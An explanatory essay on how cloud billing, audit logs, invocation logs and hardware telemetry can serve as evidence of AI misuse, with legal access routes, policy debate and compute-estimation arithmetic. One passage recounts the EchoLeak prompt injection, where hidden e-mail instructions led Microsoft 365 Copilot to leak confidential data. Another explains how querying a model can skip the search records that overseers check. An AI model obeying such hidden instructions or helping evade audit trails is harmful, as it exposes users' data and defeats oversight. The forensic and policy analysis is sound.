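# Cloud and compute provider records as after-the-fact evidence of AI misuse

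## What records providers keep and how investigators obtain them

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. A company that wants to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model often rents specialised chips from a firm that owns data centres. An organisation that only wants answers from a finished model can rent access to one and pay for what it uses. In both cases another company runs the machines, and it keeps records because it has to bill the customer, keep the hardware running and notice when somebody steals a password.

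Provider records may help investigators find out afterwards how a person or an institution misused an AI system. A misuser can wipe its own computers and tell its staff to keep quiet, but it cannot delete its supplier's billing records. Fraud investigators have relied on bank and telephone records for decades for the same reason. Whether the records of cloud and AI companies can serve the same purpose is a newer question, and little research addresses it directly. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It lists "post-incident attributions and forensics" among the purposes of record keeping, meaning establishing afterwards who was responsible and what went wrong. The paper covers firms that rent out hardware but not services that sell access to ready-made models, so for those services the best evidence is the providers' own documentation.

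Misuse here means using an AI system, or the hardware behind it, in a way that breaks the law, breaks the provider's terms or exceeds the user's own authority. Examples include a thief who runs a model on somebody else's account, a company that trains a model large enough to trigger a legal reporting duty and does not report it, and a police force or intelligence agency that uses a lawful tool to monitor people it has no authority to monitor. Misuse by a state agency is awkward to investigate because the investigators may answer to the same government.

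Several companies may hold records of the same case of AI misuse. A compute provider rents out data-centre hardware. A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, builds models and often sells access to them directly. A reseller offers other companies' models through its own service. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is both a compute provider and, through its Bedrock service, a reseller of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. A provider record is any record that one of these companies keeps about a customer's use of its service.

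### From the customer's name to the customer's words

The least intimate records identify the customer. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small compute providers and found that the providers typically collect names, e-mail addresses, telephone numbers, identity documents, card and bank details, tax identifiers and the IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) from which people use the service. Model developers and resellers need much of the same information to open accounts and take payment. The companies use it for billing, marketing, detecting fraud and meeting accounting requirements. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a careful misuser can falsify much of it.

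A billing record shows which account the provider charged, how much, for which service, in what quantity and when. For rented hardware, it shows the type and number of machines and the hours of use, information that Heim and colleagues judge very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. Providers charge for hosted models by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. In the format described in AWS's *Understanding your Amazon Bedrock Cost and Usage Report data*, the label "USE1-Claude4.6Sonnet-input-tokens" identifies a charge for text the customer sent to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of AWS's American regions. AWS lists the model's answers on a separate line at a separate price. It totals charges by the hour or the day, so no line corresponds to a single request.

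Since April 2026, AWS customers who switch the feature on have been able to see on their bill who incurred each Bedrock charge, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role* (2026). Sample rows on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, show a user named "alice" spending $0.069 on input to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $0.214 on output. If an organisation sends everybody's requests through one shared program, or gateway, the bill shows the gateway and not the person, according to AWS's *Track Amazon Bedrock Costs by Caller Identity with IAM Principal-Based Cost Allocation*.

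A management log is a list of administrative actions on an account, such as creating a server or changing a permission. Its main use is security, because it records an intruder's actions. AWS's version, CloudTrail, starts when the customer opens the account. It also records ordinary requests to a model, which AWS classes as management events. The sample entry in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* includes the account number, user name, access key, time to the second, IP address, software that made the call and model used (an image generator), but not the prompt or the image.

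Cloud providers' default logs don't cover all AI use. AWS puts requests to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, in a separate class that its CloudTrail log records only if the customer asks for it. Red Canary's *Cloud Service Hijacking*, a security company's guide last revised in 2025, says that Google's administrative audit log cannot be disabled and that visibility into the use of OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud is very limited unless the customer puts an extra gateway in front of the models.

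Compute providers also measure their hardware's power draw, the traffic between machines in a cluster, and how hard each chip is working. Each entry is a reading at one moment. Providers want these readings to find faults and run expensive equipment efficiently, and in six interviews that Heim and colleagues conducted in 2023 and 2024, they reported that they often collect them already. The readings contain no text, but they can reveal more than a bill. An engineer may be able to infer from their pattern whether a job trained a new model or served an existing one, without looking at the customer's code or data. This is called workload classification. A companion technique, compute accounting, estimates how many operations a job used from the hardware and the time.

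An invocation log records individual requests to a model and may or may not include the prompt and the answer. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes entries that contain the time, account, request ID, caller's identity, model and token counts, along with up to 100 kilobytes each of the prompt and the answer. Longer material goes into separate files. For an investigator, this is close to a transcript. But logging is off until customers turn it on for their own purposes, and AWS delivers the log to storage in the customer's own account. Investigators therefore can't assume the log is beyond a misuser's reach, since whoever controls the account also controls the log.

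The last type of record is customer content, which is whatever the customer stores or sends, including files, code, training data, prompts and the model's replies. Heim and colleagues report that firms renting out bare hardware typically cannot retain or inspect the code and data in a customer's job. Companies that host models process each prompt through their own software and check for abuse. Microsoft tells customers that its systems and staff analyse prompts and answers for harmful content and patterns of misuse, although some business customers may apply to modify the monitoring. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS temporarily keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but for most OpenAI models it keeps only what an automatic classifier has flagged.

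The company that holds a customer's prompts and outputs can change within months. *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), from the software news site InfoQ, reported that when the model launched on Bedrock, customers had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. AWS's *Data retention* now calls that setting legacy. AWS now keeps the text, and its own staff do any human review. Anthropic does not receive the text, so an investigator who relied on the launch terms today would wrongly take a warrant to Anthropic.

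### The traces of one request

Suppose an analyst asks Claude a question through her employer's in-house chat program, which runs on Bedrock. The program forwards the question under its own credentials. CloudTrail soon records the program's role, the time, the IP address and the model. If the answer is streamed, AWS adds a second entry when the stream ends, with the token counts and the original request's ID, so the two entries can be matched. AWS's example lists 18,694 input tokens and 356 output tokens.

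The charges for input and output are then combined into totals for that hour or day, so they no longer appear separately. A few chips register slightly more load, but on machines that serve many customers, nobody is likely to pick out one question from the readings. If the employer has turned on invocation logging, the full exchange is saved in the employer's storage. If AWS retains traffic for that model, it also keeps a copy that the employer doesn't control.

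AWS may well not have the analyst's name. Its records stop at the chat program unless the employer has set up the program to pass along a label for each user. Without those labels, the link between the role and a person would be in the employer's own log, if it kept one. This gap is serious when the employer is the suspect, but less so when the question is whether the organisation as a whole did something.

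The records also appear at different speeds. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes how thieves took access keys from a three-person agency and ran up $14,000 of Claude use in a day, on an account that normally cost $10 to $15 a month. CloudTrail records a call to a model within minutes, but the cost can take a day to reach the billing data, and the victims learned of the theft from the charge. The lag hardly matters in an inquiry that starts months later, when it is more useful that investigators can check the log and the bill against each other. AWS advises customers to reconcile the two by model and token type because the bill has no request numbers.

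### How the records leave the provider

A provider may start by reviewing its own records. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account, and staff reviewed it and shut it down but did not tell the police. OpenAI later explained to a Canadian minister that at the time it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Police said, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), that the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. OpenAI then gave Canadian police the account's history. For the previous eight months, OpenAI alone had decided who should know about it. OpenAI's published rule is to notify the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. On its face, that rule concerns future violence, and it would not obviously lead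 anyone to report unlawful surveillance that an agency carried out the year before.

The U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (2018), known as the Stored Communications Act, governs the disclosure of such records in the United States. Under section 2702, a provider may voluntarily give a government records other than content if the customer consents, if an emergency threatens somebody's life, or if the provider needs to do so to protect its own rights or property. It may also give such records to anyone who is not a governmental entity. Under the act, a cloud company could therefore show a customer's bills to a newspaper, although its contract or another privacy law may well forbid it. The act restricts the disclosure of content far more tightly.

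Under Section 2703, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, investigators need a stronger legal instrument to compel disclosure of more intimate records.

The least demanding step is a preservation request, which does not require a judge's approval. An agency can require a provider to keep the records it already has for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. The provider does not hand over any records during this time.

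A subpoena is a written demand for evidence, which for this purpose may come from a grand jury, a trial or an agency with statutory power to issue one. It obtains basic subscriber facts:

- name and address
- session times and durations
- length of service and types of service used
- account number or network address
- means of payment, including card or bank account number

To get other non-content records, the government generally needs a court order under subsection (d). It must offer "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. A warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause, also covers content. The statute still lets the government obtain some content without a warrant, using a subpoena or (d) order with advance notice to the customer, but OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft both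 insist on a warrant or its equivalent for content.

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 without AI services in mind. On a plain reading, investigators can use a subpoena to get the account holder's identity, card details and login times. Itemized usage charges and AWS CloudTrail entries are not on the list of records available by subpoena, which suggests that investigators need a court order under section 2703(d). Prompts and answers would require a warrant.

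These tiers of legal process suit a prosecutor better than someone investigating a government's own conduct. A legislative committee that suspects an agency of exceeding its remit has no criminal investigation to cite, so it cannot get a (d) order. An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency, can issue subpoenas under a separate statute, but under section 2703 a subpoena of this kind yields only the basic list. Consent may work better. The section lets a provider disclose records if the customer agrees, and when the customer is a public body, a new head of that body could give consent.

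Investigators must also know whose account they want, because OpenAI requires each request to identify the account unambiguously. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2025) examined a warrant for one ChatGPT user's data and asked whether prosecutors would next try "reverse prompt warrants", which seek everyone who typed a given phrase, and whether OpenAI could run such a search. A suspect may hear of the inquiry early, because OpenAI tells users about government demands before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. Anthropic has a similar policy and prefers that agencies approach the customer directly, which is sensible for ordinary requests but self-defeating when the customer is the suspect.

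Governments already use these routes. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 20 non-content requests and disclosed data in response to seven. It also received two content requests, both of which led to disclosure, and seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts. The totals do not separate cases where someone misused the AI from cases where the police only wanted a suspect's chat history. National-security demands appear only in wide bands, such as Anthropic's "0-99" for 2024.

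Private parties can obtain records through civil discovery, the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. OpenAI (2026) accepts valid civil requests for user data and says it will notify the user where it can. Discovery reaches more records when the provider is itself a party. In *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to "preserve and segregate" output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those of users who were not parties to the suit, as VentureBeat reported. OpenAI said that the order made it keep content from consumer ChatGPT and its programming interface, and that it was contesting the order.

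Investigators can also obtain records in two ways that bypass the provider's legal department. When the customer is a public body, freedom-of-information laws let outsiders request documents that the body holds, including contracts and its own copies of cloud bills. Those laws usually don't cover the supplier's files, and their exemptions for policing and national security apply to many of the agencies whose misuse would do the most harm. An employee of the provider or the customer can also leak documents to a journalist without meeting a threshold set by a court, but nobody certifies that leaked documents are complete.

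### Powers that expire

Section 2703 stays in force until Congress changes it, but some other legal powers expire on a set date unless the legislature renews them. The provision that sets the date is called a sunset clause, and the decision to renew is called reauthorization. Congress has attached sunset clauses to several surveillance powers. A city council could do the same on a smaller scale by letting its police use an AI system for two years and requiring a new vote after that. An agency that wants to keep such a power has to ask for renewal, which gives lawmakers an occasion to demand the usage records before they vote.

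## Three views on relying on provider records

An expiry date helps an investigator only if somebody kept the records and somebody else has the power to demand them. People disagree about whether anyone should rely on this. Researchers who study how governments could regulate computing hardware want providers to keep records for investigators to use. Privacy advocates fear that records kept for investigators will end up being used for surveillance. Some writers on the concentration of power doubt that investigators could catch a powerful government or AI company through a supplier's records, and they put more trust in insiders and inspectors. Few of these writers focused on misuse inquiries, and several agree with parts of more than one view.

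### The case for keeping and using the records

Heim and colleagues argue that governments often depend on what AI developers report about themselves, and that developers have growing incentives to obscure the facts. Compute providers already hold a separate account of the same activity, so Heim and colleagues want the law to require providers to keep relevant records. They think this duty matters most for unlawful use, because a developer that breaks the law may not keep adequate records of its own.

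Heim and colleagues define record keeping narrowly, as collecting and storing information. They treat checking a customer's claims and sending unprompted reports to the government as separate tasks. In many cases, they would leave the information with the provider until a warrant or other existing legal authority required its disclosure. Regulators might see high-level figures on hardware use on request, but the details would stay confidential unless enforcement or a court case required them. They have in mind the few corporate customers that train or run the most advanced models.

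Other industries already have similar duties. Airlines keep records on passengers, and some countries make telephone and internet companies keep information about their customers' activities for a set time. Advocates of record keeping develop the comparison with banks in the most detail.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose applying banks' "know your customer" rules to cloud computing. Under American law, chiefly the Bank Secrecy Act, a financial institution must identify its customers and the people who own or control them, assess the risk they pose, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. These duties create records that investigators can use later, even when the customer has good reason to hide them.

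American compute providers would do much the same for their largest AI customers. A provider would record a company's proof of incorporation, its directors and its real owners, including anyone who held at least a quarter of it. It would ask what the computing power was for and watch for use that didn't fit the answer, such as signs of training by a customer that had said it would only run a finished model. It would also keep records of whom it had supplied and whom it had turned away, partly to help investigators.

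The duty would begin at a set amount of computation. Egan and Heim suggested roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model whose training cost an estimated $50 million. At the time, only a handful of models had reached that level. A provider could use compute accounting to notice a customer approaching the threshold without opening any of the customer's files. Egan and Heim argue that the scheme can work without sacrificing privacy because the provider already has the usage figures.

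They acknowledge that the banking rules worked badly at first. From 1972 to 1985 American regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements, and few banks complied. In 1985 the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and both reports and evasion rose sharply. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones, which is known as structuring. Others hid behind shell companies. By 2022, complying with rules against financial crime cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion a year.

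An AI developer could also try structuring, by splitting a large project into pieces that each fall below the threshold or spreading the work across several providers. Providers could catch some of this by sharing information, although antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim still expect the burden to be lighter than in banking, because few providers and customers operate at the necessary scale and the companies involved are rich.

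Billing and identity records are little help in working out why an AI agent sent someone's private files to a stranger. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) want developers and the businesses that deploy agents to store, by default, all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, along with the time, location, and anonymised user and session identifiers. Their proposal is inspired by aviation and other fields where formal reporting systems collect detailed data on accidents and near misses.

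Ezell and colleagues' main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an e-mail with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal confidential information, without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but the public notices left out the details that would explain why the assistant complied. They say investigators would need the e-mail, the intermediate prompts, the assistant's output and its written reasoning to find out. Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain such material, because they depend on news reports and on what companies choose to submit.

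Because these logs are sensitive, Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports could include redacted versions, with fuller logs available to investigators on request. Companies could delete the logs after a default period unless investigators need them for longer. Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after responding, so a full investigation may be impossible. Ezell and colleagues recommend being strict about who qualifies for these agreements, which they think could reduce misuse.

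Forensic scientists have a more practical reason to want the records. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, catalogued the traces that an AI system leaves behind, from the purchase of training data to everyday use, and asked which of them investigators can already analyse. The model itself is poor evidence, because nobody has an adequate method for working out its intended purpose by examining it, and its behaviour rarely reveals whether its makers gave it a particular property deliberately. Stored prompts, outputs and log files are much easier to use, since investigators can obtain and analyse them with established techniques to learn what a user did and intended. When investigators can't access the model, Staeves and colleagues note, the provider's usage and billing records may be the only evidence left.

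European law already takes a similar approach, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, in enough detail to reconstruct how the system functioned. It also sets rules for keeping those logs and reporting serious incidents. These duties take effect in stages and apply to the companies that supply and use high-risk systems. The paper treats them as a first application of AI forensics but warns against limiting the discipline to what the law requires.

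### The case against building a store for investigators

The United States came close to adopting part of what Egan and Heim proposed. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the Department of Commerce published a draft rule under it in January 2024. The rule would have required compute providers to report when foreign customers trained large models that could assist malicious hacking, and to supply each customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

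Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, a legal analysis in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that the draft rule could lead to much more intrusive monitoring. The rule depended partly on what a model could do, but it did not explain how anyone would determine that. The amount of computation is not enough to tell, since a harmless model may be as large as a dangerous one. A provider that had to find out might need to examine the customer's model or training data. The big cloud companies have promised to limit such access, and some of their customers use confidential computing, hardware protection that hides code and data even from the provider. A government that insisted on an answer would have to make the provider build a backdoor around the encryption. Lu accepts that governments may collect objective figures such as processing power and training time, but argues that compelled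 access to encrypted content and compelled decryption tools may be unconstitutional.

Other critics worry about records that don't contain anyone's words, such as location histories, browsing data and lists of who contacted whom. These used to be of limited use in bulk because an analyst had to go through them by hand. The Foundation for American Innovation argues in *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) that AI has removed this practical limit. A modern system can combine millions of entries into an account of a person's movements, associations, habits and beliefs, and the cost per person keeps falling. On this reasoning, a record that looks harmless when a company files it may become revealing later, even if its contents don't change.

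*Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) gives a real example of this concern, citing a *New York Times* report on negotiations between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. According to the report, the department wanted to use Anthropic's AI on commercial bulk data about Americans, including their locations and web browsing, and the talks collapsed when Anthropic insisted on safeguards against mass surveillance. Scott, who directs surveillance oversight at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, expects the government's critics to face the heaviest scrutiny. Logs of what people ask AI systems would reveal at least as much about them as their browsing histories.

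Advocates of record keeping answer that the law can restrict who sees the records and why. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, an article on the law and national security site Just Security, gives reasons to distrust such restrictions. Its main example is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies inevitably also collect messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and rules limit how they may use those messages. The FBI has searched databases containing these messages millions of times for information about Americans. The court that supervises the program found the FBI's violations of the rules "persistent and widespread". They included searches for information about people arrested during protests and about political donors.

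Just Security argues that AI makes those rules easier to get around. Agencies are supposed to delete most information about Americans after five years unless an official certifies that it has intelligence value, but a language model can draft such justifications in enormous numbers. Reports replace an American's name with a label, but a model may infer the name from context. Searches for an American leave a record because an analyst has to type a name or an e-mail address. If an analyst instead asks a model who is organising a protest, the model can find the person without anyone entering either, and the record an overseer would have checked is never created.

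Politicians of both parties share some of these fears. In March 2026 Senators Mike Lee, Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren and Cynthia Lummis and Representatives Warren Davidson and Zoe Lofgren introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act. Among many other changes, the bill would require a warrant to compel disclosure of Americans' chatbot logs. EPIC and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, support it. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends it as a way to stop AI from concentrating power in the government without slowing AI development.

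Even people who favour monitoring computing hardware see the danger. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses devices built into AI chips that could report on or restrict how the chips are used. It warns that a government body monitoring the chips could learn a great deal about companies and the wider population, and might also gain control over which AI work went ahead. An attacker who broke into the system could abuse the same information. The paper holds that careful design can reduce these risks. Heim and colleagues also say that lawmakers must weigh new reporting duties against the potential for misuse or government overreach. A central store of records has a drawback when the suspected misuser is a government, because that government may control the evidence about everyone else.

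### The case that the worst misuse will escape the records

*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by the research organisation Forethought, covers areas where only governments may act, such as war, intelligence and criminal punishment. Forethought fears that officials could use AI to prosecute political enemies on an unprecedented scale, or that a commander could use military AI systems to seize a country. It does not expect AI companies to prevent this. Government contracts often require zero data retention, so the company has no prompts or answers to review. Much of the work is secret, and legislatures often lack the access and capacity to examine it.

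Some powerful users don't need a supplier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is about internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the company that developed it. It warns that people with privileged access to a very advanced system could gain power undetected and without constraint. This concern leads to an objection to relying on provider records, because when a developer or defence ministry runs its own model in its own data centre, no outside company bills for the use or logs it.

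Heim and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, arguing that a large technology company should not be able to escape record-keeping duties by calling its use internal. Egan and Heim suggest that companies using their own hardware might also monitor it and keep records. Such a rule would create records that might not otherwise exist, but the company under suspicion would keep them, and a provider's records are useful mainly because someone other than the suspect keeps them.

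A government may also control the people who would ask for the records. *AI in Government*, on the blog Schneier on Security, argues that agencies should use AI under ethical rules that independent inspectors enforce with legal backing. It then describes how, within six months, President Trump, Elon Musk and their cost-cutting office, the Department of Government Efficiency, avoided or ignored transparency and privacy requirements, and the administration fired agencies' inspectors general. Each dismissal may remove the one official with both the power and the duty to ask a provider about the agency's account, so even complete records could be of no use.

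An objector could add that misuse often lies in the user's purpose, which the user can conceal. Suppose a detective who is allowed to search for suspects with an AI tool uses it to find his former wife. The provider's log shows an authorised user making an ordinary request. Even the full text of the request may not reveal the misuse, because he may have included a made-up case number. Egan and Heim concede that, for large computing jobs, providers can collect statements from customers about their plans but struggle to verify them, and that it isn't always clear what customers are using the hardware for.

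On this view, the remedy starts with people. Forethought wants to change the rules so that national security whistleblowers can talk to Congress, and to give the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, more capacity to examine the use of AI in secret work. Individuals can also refuse an order and testify about it later. Forethought gives the example of several South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024.

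AI may make such people scarce. Forethought warns that if software takes over the work of analysts, officials and soldiers, nobody will be left to refuse an unlawful order or carry it out slowly. It therefore still sees a role for records. It proposes that agencies log all their use of AI and that the law class those logs as federal records, which agencies must preserve. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to an oversight body such as a congressional committee. Forethought considers AI systems much easier to audit than people, at least in principle, because they reason in text and produce records automatically. But it objects to leaving oversight to a supplier that has agreed by contract not to keep what its customer writes.

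### The points in dispute

How much a record proves depends on the kind of misuse. If a company trains a model above a legal threshold and fails to report it, the offence depends mostly on the amount of computation, so a customer's name and a count of chip-hours might almost be enough to prove it. The detective's offence depends on whom he searched for and why. The records Egan and Heim propose would contain neither fact. The logs Ezell and colleagues propose might contain his former wife's name, but probably not his reason for looking her up.

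Keeping records also doesn't guarantee that they will expose anything. American banks had reporting duties for 13 years before a major penalty made them take those duties seriously. Advocates can reply that the penalty worked. A sceptic will want cases in which a provider's records exposed a powerful user, and will ask how each inquiry began. If an employee or a journalist had already revealed the misuse, the records may have been able to confirm it but not to reveal it.

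The value of renewal deadlines is also disputed. Just Security credits them with making Section 702 visible, because each reauthorization brings debate and press coverage. Executive Order 12333, which permits even broader collection abroad, gets no comparable debate, and most of what the public knows about it comes from documents Edward Snowden leaked. Forethought includes sunset clauses among the safeguards it proposes for any government-led AI project. But when Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, the program continued under earlier court approvals. A deadline may therefore prompt debate about a power without ending its use, and the debate may or may not bring out new facts about how officials have used it.

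People also disagree about how long providers should keep the records. Staeves and colleagues point out that a third party may still hold data about a user after one company has deleted it, which gives investigators a second chance to find it. Zero data retention removes that chance for prompts and answers. A default retention period like the one Ezell and colleagues recommend would help with misuse that somebody notices quickly, but abuse by a secret agency may take years to emerge. Privacy advocates see early deletion as a protection, because agencies can't seize or search deleted records. Keeping records longer helps slow inquiries but also gives people more time to misuse them.

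The last dispute is over whether the loss of privacy can be limited. Heim and colleagues limit it by focusing on a few large corporations and on figures about their hardware. Lu is also fairly comfortable with such figures. But officials who misuse a chatbot or a search tool would leave traces in the logs of services that sell access to finished models. Those logs may contain the officials' words and personal details of the people they were watching. To catch such an official, a provider might have to keep information about the victims that the official was never entitled to see.

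## What logs and bills can prove about the use of AI

Even when investigators may not read a customer's files or prompts, a provider's records are good evidence of how much computing the customer used and when the work ran. They are less reliable evidence of who the customer was, because customers can lie about their identity, and they seldom show conclusively what the work was for.

### What a customer can falsify

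Heim and colleagues sort information about a customer's work into five groups. For each group, they ask whether compute providers already collect the information and whether a customer could falsify it to avoid scrutiny.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Hardware ordered and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Very hard or impossible |
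| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Only by changing the job, probably at a cost in performance |
| Load on each chip and its memory | Some providers do | Only by changing the job, probably at a cost in performance |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Does not arise, since providers normally can't see them |

A customer may need only a forged document to give a false name, but power draw is a physical measurement, so changing that reading requires making the chips do different work. The provider, not the customer, counts the machines and hours, and it loses money if its count is too low.

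When a customer rents "bare metal", meaning a whole machine without the provider's management software, the provider has trouble measuring the load on each chip. It still runs the network, so it can see how much data moves between machines. Checking what code or data a job used would require access to the customer's material, unless confidential computing advances enough for customers to prove such facts without revealing anything else.

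Logs and bills are reliable evidence only if the provider is honest. Heim and colleagues warn that when a developer and its compute provider are the same firm or close financial partners, they have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Even if the customer can't alter a bill, it is poor evidence when the provider also wants to hide the work.

### Quantity

Compute accounting rests on a simple formula, in which an operation is a single calculation, usually a multiplication or an addition:

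operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is always below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data.

President Biden's executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching that number in 90 days at 34% utilization would take about 60,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, but their stated assumptions imply far fewer.

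The calculation needs a peak speed. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations a second for the fastest version of the H100, in the 16-bit number formats that developers commonly use for training. That speed depends on sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some calculations. Without sparsity the speed is half as high, according to NVIDIA's data sheet, or about 989 trillion. The rest is arithmetic:

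- At 34% utilization, one chip performs about 336 trillion operations a second.
- Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so one chip performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in that time.
- Dividing 10²⁶ by that number gives about 38,000 chips.

On the same assumptions, 60,000 chips would perform almost 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues don't give a peak speed with their estimate, so they may have had a slower version of the chip in mind. But the H100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot, which peaks at about 756 trillion operations per second, would raise the answer only to 50,000 chips. Their figure would be right if the run lasted 57 days, or if utilization were 22% over the full 90 days. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

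An error of this size could change the outcome of a case. A company that ran 45,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization would have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and crossed the threshold. An investigator who assumed that crossing it required 60,000 chips would not have pursued the company.

A bill gives only the number of chips and the rental time, two of the four numbers needed to calculate total operations. Even when the correct peak speed is known, utilization still has to be estimated, and in large training runs it is usually between 20% and 60%. A customer that rented 38,000 H100s for 90 days could therefore have performed anywhere from 0.6 × 10²⁶ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, so the bill can't establish whether it crossed the threshold.

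A bill is more useful for clearing a customer than for proving a violation. A chip can't exceed its peak speed, so reaching a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a 16-bit format takes at least 28 million H100-hours. The minimum drops to 14 million with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. If a provider billed a customer for fewer than 14 million hours, the customer can't have reached the threshold on that provider's H100s.

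Investigators need measurements as well as the bill to show that a customer crossed a threshold. A provider that recorded the load on each chip can replace the assumed utilization with the measured figure. Power draw is a less precise substitute because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work. Heim and colleagues treat even a measured total of operations as an upper limit, because some may not have contributed to the job in question.

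European rules give an idea of how accurate such an estimate has to be. The European Union presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers must document how they estimated the total, and they may estimate it by tracking their hardware if the result is accurate to within 30%, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. An outsider who has only a bill, and doesn't know whether utilization was 20% or 60%, could not meet that standard, but might be able to with the provider's load measurements.

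Investigators also can't tell from an account's total chip-hours how much computing went into any one model. The same total could cover one large training run, a dozen small ones, or answering the public's questions with a finished model. Only the large run would have triggered Biden's reporting rule. Investigators can narrow the possibilities by checking which machines exchanged data, since machines that never communicated are unlikely to have trained the same model.

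### Type of work

The crudest way to classify a workload is by what the customer ordered, since few customers rent tens of thousands of connected AI chips for months unless they intend to train a model. More precise methods use patterns in the hardware readings. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to keep its chips at a fairly constant load, move data between machines in regular patterns and exchange little data with the internet. A service that answers users' questions is busier at some hours than at others.

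Heim and colleagues cite 95% accuracy for classifiers of this kind, from research on records from a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published readings from 3,430 jobs, each of which trained one of 26 types of neural network. They invited other researchers to identify the type from about a minute of data on the chips' load, memory, temperature and power. Tang and colleagues' own best attempt was right 93% of the time. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) exceeded 95% by summarising each job from beginning to end instead of sampling one minute of it.

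These results were good for a task with 26 possible answers, but they are of little use in judging whether classifiers can detect misuse. Every job in the collection was a training job, so the classifiers were never tested on distinguishing training from other work, or permitted jobs from prohibited ones. Heim and colleagues add that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and that commercial customers would vary more.

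*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) comes closer to what an investigator needs. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether readings from a chip can distinguish training from other work. They ran 1,404 tests on nine models of NVIDIA chip, including ordinary training, finished models answering requests, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific simulations. Once a second, they took nine readings that the chips provide without slowing down. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training runs and mistook 3.06% of the other jobs for training.

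The result depends on training examples from similar hardware. A classifier trained on data from one type of data-centre chip was usually more than 90% accurate on another, but one trained on data from consumer graphics cards often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A provider would need to train its classifier on the kind of equipment it rents out and update it when the equipment changes.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded five seconds at a time. From the fluctuations in power, their classifier distinguished training, running a finished model and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. They tested only one chip, so the method may not transfer to other hardware.

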